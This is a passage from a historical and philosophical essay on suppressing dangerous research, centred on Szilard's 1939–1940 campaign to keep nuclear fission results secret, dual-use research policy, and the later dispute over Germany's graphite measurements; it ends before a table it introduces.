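# Arguments for and against suppressing research on dangerous technologies, from nuclear fission to frontier AI

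## What suppressing research means

Suppressing research means deliberately stopping people from doing it or keeping their results from spreading. Scientists sometimes suppress their own work, and states sometimes suppress the work of scientists, usually for fear that it will help someone cause a catastrophe. Physicists argued in the 1930s over whether to suppress work that could lead to an atomic bomb, and biologists have argued since the 1970s over work on engineered organisms. The argument now extends to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

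The nuclear debate began in New York in early 1939, when Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had to decide whether to publish a discovery. On 3 March, as he recounts in his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, he and Walter Zinn found that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. If it gave off enough, a bomb might be possible. Scientists ordinarily published such results to secure credit and let others check the measurement, but publishing this one would also inform Germany. A month earlier, Szilard had written to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, one of the two physicists he thought most likely to have the same idea, that such bombs would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". Szilard wanted to keep the result secret, but Enrico Fermi, who had made the same finding in the same building, wanted to publish it. *Scientists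 with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, shows that Szilard's campaign for secrecy failed that spring and largely succeeded a year later.

### The physics behind the choice

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the neutron makes the uranium nucleus stretch like a drop of liquid, and the electrical repulsion between the two ends then tears it in half, a process called fission. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) says that one fission releases about 200 million electron volts, while the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few.

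A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. If each fission releases ν neutrons on average and a fraction f of them cause another fission, each fission leads to k = νf more. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is exactly 1, as in a power reactor, and grows if k is above 1. Measurements in Paris and New York in the spring of 1939 put ν between 2 and 3.5. The true figure is about 2.5, so at least 40% of the neutrons must cause another fission to sustain the reaction. With k = 2, the eightieth generation alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

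The other neutrons escape through the surface, or disappear into impurities or into uranium nuclei that absorb them without splitting. This last loss is severe in natural uranium because about 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split and which readily captures neutrons of intermediate speed. Slow neutrons do split uranium-235, a lighter isotope, but it makes up only 0.7% of the metal. A moderator, which is a material such as graphite or heavy water, reduces the loss by slowing neutrons through repeated collisions, past the speeds at which uranium-238 captures them, until they can easily split uranium-235. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. Ordinary water absorbs too many, so the rate at which pure carbon absorbs neutrons became militarily important in 1940.

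There are two routes to a bomb. One is to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is hard because the two behave alike chemically and differ in mass by little more than 1%. The other is to make plutonium in a reactor, where uranium-238 captures neutrons and decays by way of neptunium. Plutonium also fissions, and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it by more conventional means. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. No single discovery showed how to build either. Weart gives a partial list of nine that contributed, so anyone who hoped to keep "the secret" first had to work out which discoveries mattered.

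### Dual use

Research is dual use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Szilard saw from the start that this was true of fission. In a letter quoted in the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he expected that fission could supply power and radioactive materials in bulk, and lead "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs".

Almost any knowledge fits that description, so the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) adds a threshold in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. A dual-use problem arises when someone is deciding whether to create or spread knowledge that has good and bad uses, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible. The decision may fall to a scientist, a journal editor or a government. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) uses a narrower category,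 "dual-use research of concern". Its definition, which appears in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, covers life-science research only if one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, that others could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat.

The "current understanding" condition is hard to meet. In December 1938, a reviewer would have had no reason to stop Hahn and Strassmann, who were doing chemistry on what they took to be radium. Whether to stop Szilard's neutron measurement about ten weeks later would have been a much harder decision.

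### Forms of suppression

Restrictions on research differ in who imposes them, what they stop (doing the research, publishing it or obtaining the materials for it), and how long they last.

Voluntary secrecy is an agreement among researchers, without legal force, to withhold results. Classification is a legal order that only authorised people may see certain information. The US Atomic Energy Act has a special category for nuclear weapons information called Restricted Data, which under the "born secret" doctrine counts as classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. Censorship of publication applies to a particular text, and lawyers call it prior restraint when a government order or licence requirement blocks speech before it appears. A moratorium is a temporary halt to a kind of research, with a stated or implied condition for resuming, whereas a ban has no such condition. Relinquishment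 is a decision not to develop a technology that one could develop. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued for it in 2000, and Matthijs Maas takes up the idea in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Controls on materials restrict what people need to use the knowledge, but not the knowledge itself.

Several of the cases below come from biology. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) traces the American policy disputes in that field, and *The dual use of research ethics committees* covers the relevant laws and treaties.

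| Form | Who imposes it | What it stops | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary secrecy | Researchers and editors | Publishing | Until they lift it | A committee of American physicists withheld fission papers from journals in 1940 |
| Classification | A state | Sharing with unauthorised people | Until the state declassifies | Britain declared Szilard's chain-reaction patent secret in the 1930s, at his own request |
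| Censorship of publication | A state, by order or by pressure on editors | Publishing a particular text | Often with no set end | The NSABB asked two journals in 2011 to omit methods from influenza papers |
| Moratorium | Researchers, funders or a state | Doing the research | Until a condition is met | The US government paused funding for some virus experiments in 2014 |
| Ban | A state, or states by treaty | Doing the research | No set end | The Biological Weapons Convention forbids developing such weapons |
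| Relinquishment | Whoever could build the technology | Developing it | As long as the decision holds | The US, the UK and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons |
| Control of materials | Usually a state | Obtaining materials | As long as the rules stand | US law restricts access to dangerous biological, chemical and radiological materials |

Real cases do not always fit in one row. The 2011 request concerned two teams that had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. A government board asked for the cuts, which resembles censorship, but its advice was not binding, and the decision remained with the teams and the journal editors. The board reversed its position in 2012 after the teams revised their papers. The 2014 funding pause was firmer but narrower, since it applied only to work the government paid for. Biologists' own halt to some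 gene-splicing experiments, which led to the 1975 Asilomar conference, had no legal force. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of weapons but not the underlying microbiology.

The duration of suppression can also be misleading, because secrecy may be intended only as a delay. The physicist Gregory Breit, who ran the 1940 committee, told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

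### The argument in four premises

People who favour suppression rarely set out the whole argument, but a complete version needs four premises:

1. The research makes a grave harm more likely.
2. Restricting it would prevent that harm or usefully delay it.
3. The restriction would cost less than the harm it avoids.
4. Those who restrict have the authority and the judgement to do so.

The first three premises can be written as rough inequalities. Over some period that matters, such as a war, let b be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody does the research, p the probability if the research goes ahead in the open, and q the probability under the proposed restriction. Premise 1 is that p > b, and premise 2 is that q < p. Premise 3 is that (p − q) × H > C, where H is the size of the harm and C is the loss from restricting the research. The gap between p and b can be large while the gap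 between p and q is close to zero, for instance when a rival laboratory is about to publish the same thing. It is easy to assume the second gap after establishing only the first.

An opponent of suppression has to defeat only one premise. Opponents usually deny the first by saying that the harm is too remote to act on, or that the research protects people as much as it endangers them. Badash and colleagues report that in 1922 the British physicist Francis Aston dismissed a newspaper's call to suppress work on atomic energy by comparing the call's supporters to apelike ancestors grumbling about fire. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, called talk of using atomic energy with present means and knowledge "moonshine". He was right about the means available in 1933, but fission supplied new ones within six years. Fermi's first response to Szilard was "Nuts!",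 and when Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, asked for a number, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi and Rabi could therefore agree on the odds and still disagree about secrecy, and the same difficulty over small probabilities arises with the publication of dangerous results and with frontier AI.

The usual objection to the second premise is that someone else will make the discovery anyway. Badash and colleagues think there was no chance of suppressing fission itself in January 1939, because independent and simultaneous discovery is common in science and a secret needs the cooperation of the whole community. In Verfassungsblog, Maas answers such pessimism by arguing that the record is skewed, because people remember the weapons that states built and overlook the projects they abandoned. He counts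 about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. This is good evidence that states can hold back, but weaker evidence that scientists can keep a discovery secret. The first test of the premise is the physicists' secrecy in 1939 and 1940, followed by whether the withheld results delayed a German bomb, and then by the later history of refusals to build and controls on uranium.

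The third premise is most open to challenge over the drawbacks of restriction. Opponents, as Evans and colleagues summarise them, warn of duplicated work, researchers steered away from promising questions, and a chilling effect from the mere threat of censorship. Michael Selgelid reports in *Governance of dual-use research* (2009) that editors who published contested virus studies told critics that the papers alerted others to the need for defences, and that nobody can replicate an experiment without its methods. These drawbacks have to be weighed against the possible harm, which Evans and colleagues put at 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths for a pandemic of airborne H5N1, if it killed as high a share of its victims as the ordinary bird virus does. They also note that the laboratory strains were less deadly than that, at least in ferrets. The top of the range is eighty times the bottom, and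 the condition attached to it may be false, so the estimate shows why people worry but doesn't settle what a restriction is worth. Better evidence has to come from the losses that restrictions have actually caused, through journals' decisions on dangerous papers, state secrecy after 1945 and moratoria in biology.

The fourth premise concerns people and institutions. In *Limiting science* (1978), the biologist David Baltimore defended a traditional pact in which society sets the pace of basic research and scientists choose its direction. Selgelid doubts that scientists are good judges of their own publications, because they seldom have security training or access to classified intelligence and their careers depend on publishing. He is nearly as doubtful about officials, who tend to favour security over science and may not understand a paper's value. The problem has arisen in practice. In 2005,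 after the NSABB had unanimously approved a paper reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, the editor of *Science* wrote that he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

Evans and colleagues conclude that states may sometimes censor such work, but add that authoritarian governments also defend censorship by citing the dangers of what they censor. If so, a government's own estimate of the danger cannot by itself justify its power to silence a researcher. Free-speech law tests the fourth premise on this basis, first for weapons information and then for AI research.

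## The physicists' attempt to keep fission results secret, 1933 to 1940

Szilard tried to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret more than four years before anyone knew that uranium could split. In 1933, newly arrived in England, he began looking for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He reasoned that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it gave off two particles whenever one, such as a neutron, struck it. He did not know which element would do this, but he applied for a patent on the idea in 1934. Weart explains that a patent was the only way a scientist could then restrict what others did with his work.

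Patents are normally public, so Szilard asked the British government to keep this one secret. He warned of a small chance of building explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". He explained his ideas to the army's director of radiological research in September 1935, but the War Office replied in October that it saw "no reason to keep the specification secret". The Admiralty, which ran the navy, took over the patent and kept it secret.

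In the same year Szilard wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's plan. They thought the reaction would not work, and they suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent. They also found secrecy alien to science, which depends on open criticism to catch mistakes. None of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind could in fact have worked. He eventually agreed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Five weeks later, having heard about fission, he sent a telegram to reinstate it. If the British had accepted his plan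 in 1935, they would have restricted a field for more than three years to protect an idea that did not work, but they would also have had an agreement ready when fission was discovered.

### The dispute with Fermi and the letter to Paris

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian at Princeton, and wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot before either spoke publicly about neutrons. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he caught a cold after going out in the rain and spent a week or more in bed with a fever. Meanwhile, Fermi discussed the chain reaction at a physics conference in Washington.

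Others at Columbia had also thought of secrecy. Badash and colleagues quote the laboratory notebook of John Dunning, who wrote on 27 January that his group had agreed to keep its fission work "rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy could mean internationally. But the day before, in Washington, Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had announced the discovery of fission, and on 28 January a Washington newspaper reported it on its front page. Fission itself was now public, but physicists could still withhold results on whether a splitting nucleus gives off neutrons and, if so, how many.

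Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Fermi was following the careful physicist's rule of not asserting an effect before measuring it. Szilard was trying to prevent harm, which can require acting before the measurement is in. Fermi's rule is a good one for deciding what to print as fact, but he and Szilard had to decide what to do while nobody knew the answer, so they also had to consider how bad each possible mistake would be. Keeping quiet about a reaction that proved impossible would make a few physicists wait some months for credit, whereas publishing work on one that proved possible might give Germany a head start on a bomb. That comparison favours Szilard, provided secrecy had some chance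 of working.

The attempt at secrecy could not work without Joliot. He and Szilard were on good terms, and Joliot (1937) had offered Szilard the use of a new high-voltage accelerator in Paris. In late January 1939, Szilard learned of a telegram from Paris to a visiting physicist, which a secretary at Columbia had opened by mistake. It read "Joliot's experiments secret". Weart thinks Szilard took this as a scientist's ordinary caution about giving rivals a useful hint. Szilard guessed correctly that Joliot's group was working on fission, and decided to write to him.

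In his letter of 2 February, Szilard warned Joliot about bombs and said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication but had reached no conclusion. He did not ask Joliot to do anything, but said he would send a cable if they agreed on something. He called the letter a precaution, "and we hope an unnecessary precaution".

Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mainly to ask him to help an Italian refugee. He said he was studying uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. It must have looked to the French as if Columbia's leading physicist was competing as usual and one of his acquaintances had misgivings. Weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Hans Halban on the experiments, recalled that they assumed the Americans had abandoned the idea, so they "simply published."

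### The scheme of 31 March

Szilard had no job and no radium, so he borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium. Radium inside a block of beryllium makes the beryllium give off slow neutrons, which split uranium. Since the source produced only slow neutrons, any fast ones had to come from fission. Szilard and Zinn found them in a single afternoon, using a detector that Zinn had already built. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, borrowed the same source and confirmed the result by another method. The Columbia physicists put the yield at about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

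German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, as the physicists were finishing their papers. The physicists sent the papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the next day. Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and pressed him to hold the results back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and that he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to delay printing the papers indefinitely.

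Almost at once they learned that Joliot's team had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard objected that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He was right that the number mattered. The physicists who alerted the British and German governments that spring did so after the French published an estimate of it, not after the first French note.

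Szilard also argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, because the Americans would see his results and he would not see theirs. This argument was less convincing, because Joliot's laboratory would get all the credit if it published while Columbia stayed silent, and a laboratory that cared about priority might be content with that.

Fermi was unpersuaded but agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took several weeks over it. Szilard's friends used the time to organise. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a close friend of Halban's, sent Halban a telegram that he and Szilard had drafted. They told him that the American authors were holding back their papers, asked whether Joliot would do the same, and proposed a procedure:

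1. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had found what first.
2. The journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow.
3. The authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

The scheme was meant to preserve the usual benefits of publication while keeping the results from Germany, but Weisskopf and Szilard did not say who would decide when it was safe to print.

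The organisers recruited quickly. Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, about a "remote but not negligible" chance of grave misuse in Europe. Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge that American scientists could lose out if others published and they did not. Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society's journal to cooperate. In Washington, a group at the Carnegie Institution that had also studied neutrons from uranium agreed to withhold future papers. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and handled nearly every important American physics paper, also joined.

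Bohr, who was visiting the United States, agreed to take part although he doubted the idea. He did not expect fission to produce a devastating explosion, and he thought military experts would learn of any truly important result anyway, since the matter was already public. Badash et al. report that on 16 April he told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country", because separating enough uranium-235 was so hard.

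Bohr was right that a bomb would need an enormous effort, but he wrongly concluded that nobody would make it. The American project eventually cost two billion dollars. His doubt about secrecy was sound for the general idea, which newspapers had been discussing for weeks, but weaker for particular measurements. German physicists could not read in a newspaper how many neutrons a fission releases unless someone measured the number and published it. Although Bohr expected secrecy to fail, he was willing to try it in 1939, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to clear any fission papers with him first. He apparently did not post it straight away. After the war he argued for openness between states.

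### Why the French refused

Around 5 April Joliot, Halban and Kowarski cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about neutron work by Richard Roberts of the Carnegie Institution.

This was a misunderstanding. Roberts's group had found delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus emit over the following seconds and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French had found the neutrons that come from the fission itself. On 16 March, Science Service added to the confusion by describing the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. Weart thinks it very likely that the French saw this second release, in which case they believed that Americans had already announced what Americans now wanted to keep secret.

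Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a *Physical Review* letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. The letter was probably Roberts's paper, so the two explanations may be much the same.

Szilard cabled back that the neutrons Roberts had reported were harmless and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied, "Question studied. My opinion is to publish now." On 7 April his team sent *Nature* a second paper, with an estimate of the number of neutrons.

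Szilard's correction had no apparent effect, which suggests that the press report was not the main obstacle. Joliot explained his position in a letter on 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons and that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of doing the research. Physicists whom Szilard had not contacted were also studying the question, and journals and newspapers in France and abroad had clearly explained how much energy fission could release. He said these were his only reasons.

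Joliot's team later recalled several other reasons for publishing, which Weart collected. Joliot had little sympathy with secrecy in principle, and he thought nuclear power was much closer than nuclear weapons. His team needed money to develop that power and feared the money would go to whoever published first. They could scarcely believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially when its only visible sponsors were two refugees on the margins of Columbia's physics department. They also expected manuscripts circulating through four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

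Joliot was wrong about the competition, at least on the point that mattered most, because only Columbia was then doing a similar neutron experiment. His mistake was understandable, since Fermi thought every nuclear laboratory was working on fission and had told him so. An agreement between Paris and Columbia alone might therefore have kept the number of neutrons out of print for a while, though it is hard to say how long. The experiment required ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, but Szilard had done it in an afternoon with borrowed money.

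The organisers could never meet Joliot's demand that every capable laboratory join, because some of those laboratories were in Germany and the scheme was meant to keep them out. But he had identified a real weakness, which was that any one laboratory could end the secrecy for all the others. Philosophers now call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

The scheme also dealt with only part of the worry about priority. A journal's record of when a paper arrived could settle a later dispute between physicists, but in the meantime Joliot would have had no published discovery to show a ministry or an industrial backer when he tried to raise money.

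The lack of a known sponsor was the easiest problem to fix. By the end of March Fermi was holding back his papers and Bohr was willing to help, but Weisskopf's telegram mentioned neither of them. It named Blackett and Dirac only as people the organisers were contacting. Weart suggests the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. A letter from Fermi would have been especially useful, since he was the rival most likely to publish first if the French waited.

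Pegram, who did not know how many people had already agreed, also decided that secrecy was hopeless. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, he based this partly on a mistake by Rabi, who had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they had already spread. In fact Szilard had told Goldhaber himself and sworn him to secrecy. The French had made a similar mistake when they took a harmless press report for a leak. Such mistakes are easy to make when an agreement is confidential, because even its members cannot see who else has joined.

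The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April, and the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission followed on 22 April. Within a week, physicists had written to two ministries in Berlin and British officials were trying to buy uranium. Weart judges that the attempt had come "within an inch of success". That is fair in that, by early April, the French were the main group that had not agreed. But the agreement was only days old, and Fermi, whose results were the most important on the American side, had never believed in it.

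### The papers withheld in 1940

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that it might later be possible to establish "a sort of second line of defense". War broke out in September, and scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing much as before.

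Szilard hoped the American government would step in. Albert Einstein had signed a letter to President Roosevelt about uranium, and Roosevelt had set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard suggested to Briggs that young physicists who held back their work should receive compensation, perhaps extra salary from a special fund, because they had not yet made their names. Briggs's committee did almost nothing about secrecy. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

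In February, Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing a paper of his own, which gave detailed calculations for a reactor made of uranium and carbon that he thought would very probably work. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he planned to publish it unless the government asked him not to and also took some action on uranium. He was thus ready at least to threaten to publish, though he had begged Joliot not to. Einstein passed Szilard's warning on to the White House through an intermediary. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, a draft of his memoirs, Szilard says this led to another committee meeting, at which he agreed to a request to defer the paper.

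As late as April 1940 he was unsure whether others would support delaying publication. In drafts of a letter to Joliot, he wrote that he favoured delay but had not discussed it with anyone else, and that he could perhaps sound out his American colleagues if the French had adopted such a policy. He apparently did not know that the French had stopped publishing months before.

Over the next few weeks Szilard went from one physicist to another. He persuaded Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it extremely small, so graphite could serve as a moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping this result secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing a year earlier, now asked Fermi not to publish, and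 Fermi complied. The graphite result later became the main evidence in arguments over whether secrecy hindered the German project.

In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could be used to make plutonium. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this. Szilard answered that his own paper was secret, implying that there was an official effort to withhold papers, though none existed. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper too.

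This method depended on Szilard's hearing about each paper in time, and in June he missed one. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reported in the *Physical Review* of 15 June that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces neptunium, the first step in the process that Turner had described. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Joliot had turned down a request for secrecy, but McMillan and Abelson had simply failed to connect their work on new elements with the fission problem, and the paper that would have made the connection obvious was the one Turner had just withheld. Authors can hold back only what they recognise as dangerous, and secrecy may keep them from recognising it. To catch such a paper, somebody had to read both the withheld work and the new submissions.

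### Breit's committee and what had changed

Breit, who had discussed the problem at length with Szilard and Wigner, was a member of the National Research Council, the advisory arm of the National Academy of Sciences. He proposed censorship at a council meeting, in April 1940 according to Smyth and around the beginning of June according to Weart. The council created a committee to oversee publication in all fields of possible military interest, with Breit in charge of uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them.

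When an editor was unsure about a paper, he sent it to Breit, who mailed copies to the other members of his subcommittee and told the editor their decision. They allowed harmless papers to be published and circulated sensitive ones only to a small number of researchers. Within a few weeks the system covered all American work on fission.

Weart emphasises that physicists ran the secrecy effort without any government participation. No law obliged anyone to comply, and no official gave orders. But Smyth lists Briggs, who directed a federal laboratory and chaired the president's committee on uranium, as a member of the uranium subcommittee. The government therefore had some involvement, though it left the initiative to the scientists.

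Smyth calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication". It was still nominally in force in June 1945, but by then most American physicists had moved into war work and the committee was receiving almost no papers.

The war made physicists more willing to cooperate. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then overrunning France. But American publication had continued after fighting began in Europe nine months earlier, so the outbreak of war alone was not enough to stop it.

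The war had also reduced the number of people who had to agree. In 1939 the organisers had needed the agreement of physicists in Paris, Copenhagen and several British institutions, as well as the Americans. By June 1940 the British, French and Germans were already withholding their results, so an agreement among Americans stopped most of the remaining publication. Soviet physicists were still free to publish, but Americans could no longer justify publishing by arguing that Joliot would soon publish the same results.

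The 1939 scheme had no body to decide which papers were safe to print, and the committee filled that role. Tate's journal had been part of both attempts, so the physicists could already stop a paper there. In 1940 they gained a group that read the papers together and could see how one bore on another. Breit could also approach editors as an academician acting through a national council, whereas Szilard had approached Joliot as a private individual. The committee and the fall of France came within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to say how well the committee would have worked in a calmer year.

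Compensation probably mattered least. The 1939 scheme had already protected priority by using the date a journal received a paper, and Szilard's fund for young physicists had come to nothing. Breit promised eventual publication, with an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. His promise was more credible than any Szilard could have made, but it took a long time to keep. Five years later, Smyth could only hope that at least some of the papers would appear after the war, so that their authors would receive proper credit.

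## Whether withholding results delays a weapon

In 1939, Bohr, several physicists at Columbia and the French team all told Szilard much the same thing, that secrecy was futile because the Germans would learn about the chain reaction anyway. The strong form of this inevitability argument holds that suppression achieves nothing, and the weak form holds that it only delays a weapon. The weak form is easier to defend, but it is hardly an objection to secrecy in wartime, when delay may be all that anyone wants. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, estimate that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 only if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940, and that even then it would probably have failed. On that schedule, a year's delay would have been enough to prevent a German bomb by 1944.

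The physics of the period supports the argument. According to Weart, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union separately concluded between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator. Szilard's withheld reactor paper came out of this work. At the same time, Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, was writing a reactor theory for the German army.

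### A rule for delay

Withholding a result delays a rival only if nothing else is holding the rival up. The delay lasts from when the rival needs the result until it would have found the result on its own.

Suppose a rival designing a reactor must choose a moderator in month 10. If the key measurement has been published, the rival can use it and carry on. If it is secret, the rival must make the measurement itself, which takes until month 18, so secrecy delays the rival by eight months. But if the rival's uranium will not arrive until month 15, the project would have had to wait until then anyway, so secrecy adds only three months. If the uranium arrives in month 24, secrecy adds no delay. And if a spy delivers the measurement in month 12, secrecy delays the rival by at most two months, however long its own physicists would have taken.

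Let n be the month when the rival needs the result, s the month when it would get the result without publication, and h the month when the last other obstacle clears. Withholding the result delays the weapon by max(n, s, h) − max(n, h) months.

The rule assumes that the rival is already at work. But a publication can also persuade a government to start a project, so every later step comes sooner. A rival that measures the quantity wrongly and trusts the result may also lose far more time than one that knows it has no answer. Historians have found examples of both effects in the history of fission research, though the example of the second has recently come into doubt.

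### What the French paper set off in 1939

The French paper estimating the number of neutrons per fission clearly prompted governments to act. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the government and begin experiments with uranium. Georg Joos and, independently, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote the letters that reached two Berlin ministries that spring. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences about uranium.

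It is harder to say how much time the paper saved Germany. Any well-equipped laboratory that thought of counting the neutrons could have done so. When war broke out in September, the German army took over the uranium research and would have had its own reasons to investigate. If Joliot had not published, the German project might therefore have taken some months longer, but probably not years.

The paper also helped Germany's enemies. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian places the turning point of the American project in 1941. American officials thought a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort until a British emissary persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, that the United States could build one. The British owed much of their confidence to a March 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham,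 who had worked out that a bomb should use fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235. The French paper helped start the British research, though it can't be credited with everything that followed. The rule for delay leaves out any such benefit to one's own side.

### The graphite measurement

For decades, graphite supplied the best evidence that secrecy had slowed Germany. In the standard account, which Weart gives, Fermi agreed in 1940 to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg then measured the absorption themselves and got too high a figure. German physicists gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Because the American figure was secret, nothing alerted them to the mistake. Weart writes that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. By the rule above, Germany needed the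 result in January 1941 and never found it, so secrecy delayed Germany for the rest of the war.

Heisenberg encouraged this version. In a 1967 interview he blamed Bothe for leaving air between the graphite blocks, because the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons.

Park, Herzele and Koeth reject most of this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), which the *European Physical Journal H* published in 2025. They translated the German wartime reports and recalculated the results with modern data.

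The dispute turns on carbon's capture cross section, which expresses how readily a nucleus captures a neutron as if it were the area of a target. For carbon the area is a few millibarns, where a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres. Bothe and Jensen put a neutron source inside a sphere of Siemens graphite bricks and measured how far the neutrons spread before nuclei captured them. From this distance, the diffusion length L, they calculated the capture cross section:

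σ_capture = 1 / (3 N² σ_scatter L²)

Here N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume and σ_scatter is the cross section for deflecting a neutron without capturing it. With L at 36 centimetres, the graphite's absorption cross section was 9.2 millibarns. To measure the effect of impurities, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash. The ash accounted for only about 1.7 millibarns, so they attributed the other 7.5 to carbon. Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns. Another theorist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that no reactor would work above 7.8. Bothe's margin of error was 1 millibarn either way, so the true value could have been on either side of Höcker's limit. He concluded that carbon was hardly suitable unless the uranium was enriched first.

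Park and colleagues find two errors behind the figure of 7.5. First, Bothe used a scattering cross section of 4 barns instead of the modern value of 4.93, which made every capture value about 20% too high. The Americans made the same error, using almost the same number from a 1935 measurement at Columbia. Second, Bothe missed much of the boron in his graphite, which captures neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon. He looked for it in the ash of burned graphite, but much of it had escaped as gas. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported that boron might explain Bothe's result, and by March 1942 he put the contamination at about seven boron atoms per million of carbon. When Park and colleagues simulated graphite with that much boron, the capture matched Bothe's corrected data to within 1%. Even 1% of air would have more than doubled the capture, so Heisenberg's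 explanation fails.

Bothe was therefore badly wrong about pure carbon but fairly close on the graphite Germany could buy. The corrected figures, in millibarns, show how much worse that graphite was than the American grades. The last column gives the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities together.

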